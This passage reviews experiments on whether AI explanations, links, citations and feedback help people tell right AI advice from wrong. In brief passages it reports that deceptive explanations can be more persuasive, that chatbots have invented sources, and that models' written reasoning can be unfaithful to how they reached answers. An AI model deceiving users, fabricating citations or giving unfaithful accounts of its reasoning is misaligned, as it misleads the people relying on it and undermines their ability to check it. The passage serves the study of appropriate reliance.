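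$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If the cue is only that there is an explanation, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. How convincing the explanation is could be a better cue. Suppose that the AI is right 84 per cent of the time, and that 80 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. A convincing explanation should then raise the user's estimate slightly, to 87.5 per cent, while an unconvincing one should move it much further, down to about 72 per cent.

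For the logic questions, the researchers wrote equally polished arguments for right and wrong options, so the last fraction was probably close to 1 by design. Wrong answers would be easier to catch if the system argued badly for them. But today's language models can argue fluently for almost any option, so this part of the experiment is more relevant now than it was then.

Few people used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues classified a sample of participants' descriptions of how they worked. Among those who saw explanations, 42 per cent mentioned using them, but only about 5 per cent mentioned using them to test the AI's reasoning, while 9 per cent mentioned using the highlights to read faster.

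The researchers also tried explanations that changed with Marvin's confidence. When confidence was low, the display also highlighted the best evidence for the other verdict. People agreed with these low-confidence recommendations less often than when they saw evidence for only one side, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves, and they got no help with errors Marvin made confidently.

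People still liked the best of these explanations, which were adaptive and written by an expert. For beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. For logic questions, the figures were 63 and 45 per cent. A company that chose between the two designs by asking users would therefore pick the explanations without gaining any accuracy.

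### Explanations with nothing in them

If people respond to the mere presence of a reason, an empty reason, which psychologists call placebic, should work too. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, people were more likely to let someone use a photocopier if the request included "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) recounts that people accepted less informative excuses when the inconvenience was small. Langer and colleagues proposed that people examine a reason carefully only if something prompts them to.

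The same thing seems to happen with software. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations increased trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. A rise in trust is therefore no evidence that anyone has understood the system, though the result doesn't show that people accepted more wrong recommendations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) suggests that false explanations can persuade people as well.

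Explanations can also lower trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that act on explicitly programmed beliefs, desires and intentions. People who saw a full explanation of an agent's behaviour trusted it less than people who saw none, even though the system was trustworthy. A shorter, contrastive explanation, which says why the agent did one thing and not another, led to more trust than the full one. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or complex. Steyvers and colleagues, however, found that longer explanations made readers more confident in a language model's answers. Perhaps people find long passages of ordinary prose reassuring but long lists of an agent's goals tiring, though no experiment has compared the two.

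### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues think researchers gave up on explanations too early. In their view, people are not doomed to overrely on AI. They weigh the effort of checking its advice against the benefit. In a simplified form, checking pays if

$$p \times b > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the advice is wrong, $b$ is the benefit of replacing a wrong answer with the right one, and $c$ is the cost of checking. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as the task itself doesn't reduce $c$, so people have no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that this happened in Bansal's experiment. People could easily judge a review without help, while the arguments about logic questions were hard to follow.

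To test the idea, the researchers used mazes, where an explanation could make an answer much easier to check. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot studies. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's path on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Another kind described the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which participants had to trace for themselves.

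In each of the first four studies, the researchers changed one part of the trade-off and measured how often people accepted a wrong exit.

| What changed | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | Highlighted paths made no clear difference in small or medium mazes but reduced overreliance in large ones (1.74) |
| Form of the explanation | 340 | Less overreliance with highlighted than with written paths, in medium mazes (1.63) and large ones (1.63) |
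| Visibility of the error | 286 | No overreliance at all when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Payment per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance at 50 cents than at 1 cent (0.93) |

The numbers in brackets appear to be differences in log-odds, so 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong exit were almost six times as high without the highlighted path. The second and third studies reused many participants from earlier ones, and only 15 people saw the blue paths, so the figure of zero is promising but imprecise.

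Written paths were no better than no explanation, although they contained the same information as the highlighted paths. This is good evidence for the effort account, because the two displays differed mainly in how much effort they took to check.

The payment study shows why small rewards make people careless. If an AI is wrong one time in five, someone who checks its answers perfectly earns on average an extra 0.2 cents per maze when a correct answer pays 1 cent, and an extra 10 cents when it pays 50. Most experiments on AI advice pay people little for accuracy, so these experiments may find more overreliance than there would be at work.

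In a fifth study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until people were about equally willing to do either. People valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation of a medium maze than of a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

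Fewer wrong answers accepted could mean only that people had become more cautious. In the large mazes, however, highlighted paths also raised overall accuracy compared with the suggestion alone, which caution by itself would probably not have done. (This was an exploratory result.)

But a wrong path in the mazes always crossed a wall, so anybody who followed the line was certain to find the error. Bansal's tasks lacked such a clear sign. A careful reader could follow every sentence of the argument for a wrong logic option and still find it convincing. An explanation that helps people catch errors must therefore be easy to check and must look different when the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied only how easy the explanations were to check. They acknowledge that real systems don't produce such perfect explanations, and that highlighted words or image regions give only partial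 information about why a model chose an answer.

The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment also benefited from a display that let them spot a faulty step in the aid's calculations.

The effort account also implies that people should check an AI's answers less as the AI becomes more accurate. If it is wrong once in a hundred answers, checking is worthwhile only when the effort is less than a hundredth of the harm an error would do. People who check less for this reason will accept nearly all of the remaining errors. This is overreliance by the usual definition, but it is sensible for most everyday questions.

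### Making people think first

A designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, instead of making the advice easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. The researchers tested three "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for measures such as checklists that interrupt quick judgements.

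Participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it by giving the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and similarity of flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. The analysis covered 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom tried two of the study's designs. In the simple designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these designs also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people saw the suggestion only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on the design. Those who answered first could then change their answer.

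| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

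When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation at once did far worse than people with no AI. The forcing designs reduced this harm by less than half. No forcing design was significantly better than another.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people in the forcing designs also rejected more good advice. The published averages imply that they chose the right ingredient in about 67 per cent of cases where the AI was right, compared with about 72 per cent in the simple designs. This puts d′, a measure of how well people told good advice from bad, at about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without. These rough estimates suggest that forcing made people slightly better at telling the two apart, but also more cautious in general. With a more accurate AI, the extra caution could lower accuracy by more than the better discrimination raised it.

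Forcing also takes users' time and may make them like the system less. A 30-second wait for each meal adds six minutes over 12 meals. People rated the forcing designs significantly more complex than the simple ones. Buçinca and colleagues also say that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but trust and the wish to use the system did not differ significantly between forcing and simple designs. Their better evidence is a correlation between trusting or liking the system more and doing worse when it was wrong.

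Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. Their strictest measure of performance was how often people found both the right ingredient to remove and its best replacement when the AI was wrong. With forcing, people with a high need for cognition improved from 2 to 11 per cent on this measure. People with a low need went from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change. But both groups clearly improved at finding the ingredient to remove, so how unequal the benefit is depends on which measure matters more to the reader.

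### Explanations across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review, found no general benefit from explanations. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly affected how well people and AI did together, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both.

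The result does not fully support that recommendation. Many of the experiments measured only performance. An explanation that makes people accept more right advice and more wrong advice can leave performance unchanged but still do harm in the cases that matter. The average also combines explanations like the highlighted path with others like the written one, and results varied enormously between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that an explanation's effect depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

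What people already knew mattered more. When they were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. On the bird task, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. On the hotel review task, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites research in which no kind of explanation helped users much if they knew little about the subject.

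Later work has not reversed these findings. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update with little human involvement, estimates that humans and AI working together perform 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, with an interval that overlaps the one from 2024. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that in controlled studies, explanations can increase reliance without improving joint decisions, and that their value depends on the effort they demand, which is broadly consistent with the experiments above.

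### Reasoning written by a language model

Most of these experiments used short, fixed explanations, but language models can now write several paragraphs of reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before or alongside an answer. This reasoning could contain a false premise or a step that doesn't follow, which would be the equivalent of a path through a wall. It could also be a longer and more fluent version of Marvin's arguments.

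To find out whether people trust an explanation for its reasoning or its style, researchers have to vary the two separately. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does this with moral judgements about pictures. Participants see a scenario, a model's chain of thought and its verdict. Some of the reasoning leaves out something important, contradicts itself or invents facts, and the researchers also vary how confident it sounds. Trust is useful if it depends on the flaws rather than the tone. The researchers note that users in earlier studies often relied on how plausible an explanation seemed rather than whether it was correct.

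Showing the steps may even discourage checking, as the diagram of a model's reasoning seems to have done in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment.

People do pay attention to the content of the reasons when the question is about values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in the United States and Britain read advice written by a language model on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They used a questionnaire to find out which values each person ranked higher, and set up three advisers based on the answers. The first shared the person's values and recommended the option those values favoured. The second recommended the same option, but for reasons based on the competing value. The third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option.

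People most often wanted to ask the third adviser, choosing it 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the adviser that shared only their decision. The researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some people may have preferred the "opposite" option. Still, reasons that appeal to a person's values seem to make an adviser attractive even when it reaches a different decision from theirs.

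The preference weakened when people imagined giving the same advisers a task. They chose no adviser in 12 per cent of cases when they would consult one, but in 38 per cent when the adviser would act for them. These dilemmas have no right answers, so the study can't show whether people's trust was calibrated. But it suggests a risk that when a question does have a right answer, people might accept a wrong one because it appeals to their values.

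A language model's written reasoning also may not describe how the model reached its answer, because nothing in the way it writes text guarantees an accurate report of its own calculations. If the answer comes first, the explanation may just be text that fits it, as Steyvers and colleagues suggested. If the reasoning comes first, it can affect the answer, but so can influences left out of the reasoning. The current text of *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) cites 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues in which models' chains of thought were easy to understand but did not match their internal logic. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful.

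*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that the explanations models give of their own answers should not be called explanations, and proposes "exoplanations" instead. It warns that they can give users false confidence in invented statements, and that users who discover that an explanation doesn't match how the model produced its answer may lose trust in the system even where it is reliable.

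How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what the user wants to learn. Someone who follows a highlighted path through a maze can confirm that it reaches the exit whether or not the AI found the exit that way, and a valid proof is valid however the model produced it. But a user may also want to know whether to trust the system with the next case. Suppose a model recommends a drug and writes that it considered the patient's kidney function. A doctor can check the kidney function and judge whether the drug is safe for this patient. The doctor can't tell from the text whether kidney function affected the recommendation, so they can't count on the model to consider it for the next patient.

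## Explanations, sources and reasons for doubt that users can check

A chatbot's answer often contains material that readers can check, such as figures, quotations and links, even if the chatbot's reasoning doesn't show how the model reached that answer. In experiments, this material has sometimes helped people reject wrong answers. But many people never look at it, and its mere presence can make them trust an answer more.

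### Explanations and links compared

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of explanations and links separately and together. In the experiment, 308 Americans answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation, one with three links, and one with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. They received no feedback.

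The researchers took the questions from books of surprising facts and kept the 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. Theta's wrong answers therefore often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
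| d′ (calculated from these shares) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Confidence in own answer where Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question where Theta was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

A negative d′ means that people were more likely to accept wrong answers than right ones, which is unsurprising with such misleading questions. The changes between columns matter more than the values themselves.

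Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Averaged over answers with and without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers from about 70 to 79 per cent and of wrong answers from about 73 to 80 per cent, so people became hardly better at telling them apart. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, links raised acceptance of right answers from about 73 to 77 per cent and lowered acceptance of wrong answers from about 81 to 73 per cent.

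A designer may still have reason to show an explanation as well as links. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, showing both would produce more correct answers than links alone once the system was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent accuracy, people would get about 74 per cent of questions right with both and 69 per cent with links alone. Someone who accepted every answer without reading the links or explanation would get 90 per cent, so the explanation would help only because people were rejecting too many correct answers.

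Links were also unusually likely to help in this experiment. ChatGPT wrote Theta's answers, but the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Readers could therefore often find the correct fact by opening a link when ChatGPT's text was wrong. A system that takes a false claim from an unreliable website would link to that website, where readers would find the same false claim.

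### Why a link can raise trust without being opened

Participants opened a link for only 26 per cent of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. The links still made answers seem better justified to people who didn't open them. Those people rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.08 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.58 among those who opened at least one link. Answers without links averaged about 4.1, and one participant called missing links "a red flag".

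It is reasonable to put some trust in a human author's citations without checking them. An author who cites a source risks embarrassment if a reader looks it up and finds that it doesn't support the claim, so the citation is some evidence of care. But if a chatbot attaches links to every answer, their presence doesn't help readers judge which answers to trust.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect people's trust in ChatGPT's answers. In the study, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. Some people saw citations that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and moving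 the mouse over it showed the web address.

People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. According to the abstract, random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Few people could have noticed which citations were random, because they checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 answers, or about 10 per cent.

People who checked a citation reported less trust in the answer. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. The abstract reports a decrease in trust when people checked, but the correlation doesn't show which came first. A doubtful answer may have prompted the check, or seeing the web address may have caused the doubt. The researchers did not score the answers for accuracy, so the extra trust in answers with citations may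 often have been deserved, although the random citations gave people no reason for it.

Real systems also produce citations that don't support their claims. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements, and a medical case study from the same year in which ChatGPT invented sources. Those systems are now old, so the findings are weak evidence of how common the problem is today. Neither Kim's experiment nor Ding's tested citations to genuine pages that are on the right subject but don't support the claim. Readers would probably find these harder to notice than random web addresses, because they would have to read the page.

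### Contradictions inside an explanation

Readers can sometimes find an error from the answer alone. One wrong answer from Theta included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Another included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave figures of 64 per cent for skin and 83 per cent for lungs.

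A reader who spots a contradiction in an explanation knows that something is wrong, even without knowing the subject. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. In this set, a contradiction was therefore a reliable sign of a wrong answer, but contradictions exposed only a quarter of the errors. Explanations without contradictions deserved little extra trust, since 12 of those 21 (57 per cent) supported right answers, compared with 50 per cent of all 24 explanations.

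People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, clearly fewer than the 83.3 per cent they accepted when it was consistent. Most people still missed the contradiction or ignored it. The researchers also write that contradictory explanations led to less overreliance than no explanation at all. However, people accepted about 73 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation, and the gap of 3.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A contradiction seems to cancel the extra trust that an explanation brings, without necessarily making people more careful than they would be with no explanation.

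All the contradictions came from three questions rather than being added at random, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct, which may have produced more contradictions. A model that gives the right population figures while defending a false conclusion is likely to contradict itself, whereas one that gets the figures wrong can give a consistent false answer. Kim and colleagues report that the texts resembled ChatGPT's ordinary answers, but errors in everyday use could still come with contradictions less often.

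Asking ChatGPT for further explanation did not help much in an earlier part of the study, where 16 people used it to answer questions while thinking aloud. They then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or for reasons the answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same final answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Checking a source helped some of them more. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, and noticed only after looking at the sources that ChatGPT had the board size wrong.

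### Fact-checking with the evidence on the page

When a link leads to another website, the relevant sentence may be hard to find there. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that effort by putting two short passages of evidence on the same page as the AI's verdict, each of which opened with one click. (This study is separate from the experiment with chatbot screenshots by Warren, Eser and colleagues.) The 208 participants judged the AI's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, such as a claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI, a mid-sized language model called Qwen2.5-14B, labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage.

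Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, with five minutes for each claim. The AI was right about half the claims. The three groups saw different text beside the verdict:

- An explanation of the verdict described how the evidence supported it.
- An explanation of the uncertainty described which parts of the evidence agreed or conflicted with the claim or with each other, and how this raised or lowered the AI's certainty.
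- The group without an explanation saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| d′ (calculated from these shares) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Good decisions (calculated) | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
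| Opened both passages for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Trust in the system (10–50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |

The researchers report no separate score for accuracy. "Good decisions" counts using a right verdict or choosing more research when the verdict was wrong.

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, how confident they were or how much they said they trusted the system. But people given an explanation read less of the evidence. Between 55 and 57 per cent of them opened both passages every time, compared with 83 per cent of those without one. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement, but they decided about equally well with or without one. The explanations may still have saved them some reading by picking out the important parts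 of the evidence.

The test was not quite fair to explanations of uncertainty. Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Its certainty percentage therefore gave no indication of whether a verdict was right, yet people used 63 per cent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of the low-certainty ones. Making that percentage easier to understand could not help them, so an explanation of why the AI was unsure could help only if the conflicts it described revealed an error.

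Some of the explanations were also confusing. For the windmill claim, the AI gave the verdict "false" with 31 per cent certainty. That verdict fits the evidence, but the explanation cited the same sentence, which reports that a professor had *not* made the claim, as a reason both for and against it. Readers who took the contradiction as a sign of error would have rejected a good verdict. Contradictions help readers spot errors only if they are rarer in explanations of right answers than in explanations of wrong ones.

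Warren and colleagues conclude that making evidence accessible has powerful effects. Their results are encouraging, since people used only about 36 per cent of wrong verdicts, but every group had the evidence, so the results can't show how much was due to the evidence rather than the task. Participants did not have to find the right answer themselves, and they could choose "more research" without penalty. They chose it for about 27 per cent of the right verdicts too.

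Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this study, so the thesis is not an independent replication.

### Trust and the use of evidence

People who reported more trust in the fact-checking system followed its advice more often (r = 0.425). They less often reported basing a decision on the evidence (r = −0.29) and more often reported using the AI's explanation (r = 0.26). These correlations are consistent with Ding's finding that checking is associated with lower trust, but they are modest. Differences in trust account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the reported use of evidence.

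Participants rated their trust after the task, so trust may have made them check less, or finding mistakes when they checked may have lowered their trust. The correlations also don't show whether participants who trusted the system more made worse decisions, because the correlations combine right and wrong verdicts.

The paper's correlations between trust and following advice are inconsistent. It reports a positive correlation of 0.425 for all participants together but negative correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 for the three groups. The groups hardly differed in average trust or in how much advice they followed, so combining them could not turn three negative correlations into a clearly positive one. The three figures average −0.29, which is also the overall correlation between trust and the use of evidence, so the researchers may have printed the group results for evidence under the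 wrong heading.

Participants also wanted to know where the evidence came from. The researchers had removed the sources' names to prevent bias for or against particular outlets, and told participants to assume that the passages were reasonably reliable. Some still tried to judge the sources' quality, often by whether a passage contained statistics, which may make it look credible but which any source can include.

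### Explanations tied to the words of a question

Experts can check some explanations against what they already know. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on a first answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time.

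Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent, meaning that teams gave up a wrong first answer more often. This does not mean that their accuracy rose by 12 per cent. The paper gives no starting rate, and the increase could be relative or in percentage points, so a rate of 50 per cent, for example, could have risen to either 56 or 62 per cent. The figure also leaves out cases where an explanation led a team to abandon a right answer, so it cannot show whether teams became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

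The researchers did not assign the explanations at random. Better AI systems may cite more clues and also give more right answers, or clues may be easier to cite in easy questions. Teams also seldom mentioned explanations as their reason for choosing an answer. When teams revised an answer, an observer attributed 4.4 per cent of their choices to an explanation, 35.0 per cent to the players' own knowledge and 54.8 per cent to agreement between the two AI systems.

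The study gives better evidence about which explanations deserve trust. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation, using GPT-4o to rate some of them. They tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations the players chose.

| Feature of the explanation | Predicted whether the AI was right | Predicted the players' choice |
|---|---|---|
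| Understood the question (rated by GPT-4o) | 76% | Near chance |
| Cited specific clues (rated by GPT-4o) | 74% | Among the ten best predictors |
| Contained quotation marks | Weakly | 70% |

For comparison, an AI answer picked at random was right 59.4 per cent of the time, so always predicting "right" would succeed in about 59 per cent of cases. Guessing at random which of two explanations players chose would succeed in 50 per cent.

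Citing specific clues was the only feature among the ten best predictors of both whether an explanation attracted players and whether the AI was right. Quotation marks also attracted players but were a poor guide to whether the AI was right. A quotation, like an unopened link, looks like evidence before anyone checks it. Telling a model to quote the question more often might therefore make its explanations more persuasive without making them more informative.

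In one game, an AI system gave the same answer as a team's first one, with 95 per cent confidence. A second system gave a different answer with 80 per cent confidence, but based its explanation on the text of the question. The players switched to the second system's answer, which was right. They had the question in front of them and knew the subject well enough to judge whether the text supported that answer.

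### When checking helps

People have to look at the material before it can help them, and how often they do so varies enormously.

| Study | What people had to do | How often they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Move the mouse over a number to see a web address | About 10% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, online | Open a link to another website | 26% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, thinking aloud | Look at sources during a video call with a researcher | 64% of cases with sources |
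| Warren and colleagues | Open a passage on the same page | 64% of people opened both passages for every claim |

Ease of access cannot explain all of this, because moving a mouse takes less effort than opening a website. People also looked more when a researcher was watching and when their task was to evaluate the AI. Ding's participants asked whatever came to mind and only had to rate the answers, so they had little reason to check. This fits the effort account of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

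People can still accept a wrong answer after opening its source. In Kim and colleagues' online experiment, people who opened a link accepted 63 per cent of Theta's wrong answers, compared with about 76 per cent for those who didn't. The pages were mostly accurate, but readers had to find the relevant fact and see that it conflicted with the answer. A short passage makes the fact easier to find. The trivia players could often judge a clue from their own knowledge, which someone reading about an unfamiliar disease can't do.

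Checking also takes time. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they did not. Suppose opening links caused the whole difference in accuracy, and Theta was right nine times in ten. Someone who opened links for ten answers would then spend about ten more minutes and get about 0.75 more answers right. Most of that gain would come from accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected, and only about 0.13 from catching the wrong one. The extra time may be worthwhile for checking the dose of a medicine but not for a trivia question. None of these experiments varied how much time people had, so we can only guess how time pressure affects checking.

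The material must also be able to show that the answer is wrong. If the system placed a quoted passage beside each claim, readers wouldn't have to search for it, but the system would choose what they see. Warren and colleagues warn that a selective quotation could be highly persuasive. A reader with plenty of time might open the quotation, understand it and still accept a wrong answer because the sentence contradicting that answer was left out.

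## Learning from repeated use, with and without feedback

People who can't tell whether an answer is right from its text or sources may still find out later, for example when a program fails to run or a pharmacist corrects a dose. Such feedback could teach them how much to trust the next answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong, but only if they saw the correct answers.

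### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a pool's water level rises or falls (it falls) when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the water. In a preliminary study, 90 students got only 47 per cent of the questions right, no better than guessing.

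Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answer after each conversation. The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, told to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record, with the adviser arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In every group it agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so people couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them.

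In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how often people gave in. Within each experiment, all groups faced the same kind of opposition in this conversation, so differences between them show the effect of the adviser's record.

The type of last question varied between experiments. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants had little confidence in their answer, and the adviser was right for about half of them. In Experiment 3, the researchers used the question that the participant was surest of among those they had answered correctly, so the adviser was always wrong. In Experiment 4, participants were again confident, but the adviser was right about half the time.

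### What people learned about the adviser

The table gives the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
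| 3: One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people relied much more on an AI that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. In Experiment 3, people without feedback relied slightly more on the always-wrong AI (48 against 38 per cent), but there were only 97 people in those two groups combined, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Groups this small could also hide a modest benefit from experience. Experiment 3 gives stronger evidence for the role of feedback than Experiments 1 and 2, because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, while the earlier two took place at different times.

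The one-line hints named an answer and gave no reasons. People followed them far less than they followed the AI in conversation (17 against 42 per cent across all groups), but those who got feedback still followed hints more when earlier ones had been right. This effect of past accuracy was not significantly smaller than in conversation. People may therefore have learned whether this source's answers were worth following without forming anything like a relationship with it.

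People relied heavily on the AI from the start. In Experiment 4, those who disagreed with it in the first conversation deferred to it 83 per cent of the time. By the last conversation, the figure was 90 per cent for an AI that had always been right and 55 per cent for one that had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that bad experience lowers trust in these systems more than good experience raises it.

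The evidence that users lost trust is stronger than the evidence that they did not gain it. The adviser was right in about 80 per cent of the first disagreements but only half of the last ones, so the starting acceptance rate was too high for a fair comparison. When the researchers compared conversations with a similar share of true answers, a good record seemed to raise acceptance from 74 to 90 per cent, though another method of comparison left the increase uncertain.

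### A good record and a wrong answer

Feedback helped people tell a good adviser from a bad one, but it did not clearly help them tell the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones. In the last conversation of Experiment 1, people accepted 76 per cent of right answers and 82 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.2, not reliably different from zero. When the AI with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer, 96 per cent of people accepted it.

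In Experiment 3, feedback therefore had opposite effects in the two groups. It reduced the share of people who gave up a correct answer on the bad adviser's advice from 48 to 21 per cent. But when the adviser had been right four times, feedback raised that share from 38 to 67 per cent. Those people had good reason to defer, because they had learned that the AI was right both times it disagreed with them and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Deferring would have served them well if the AI had continued to perform as before. But a track record, like an accuracy figure, describes the adviser as a whole and can't show which answer is the exception.

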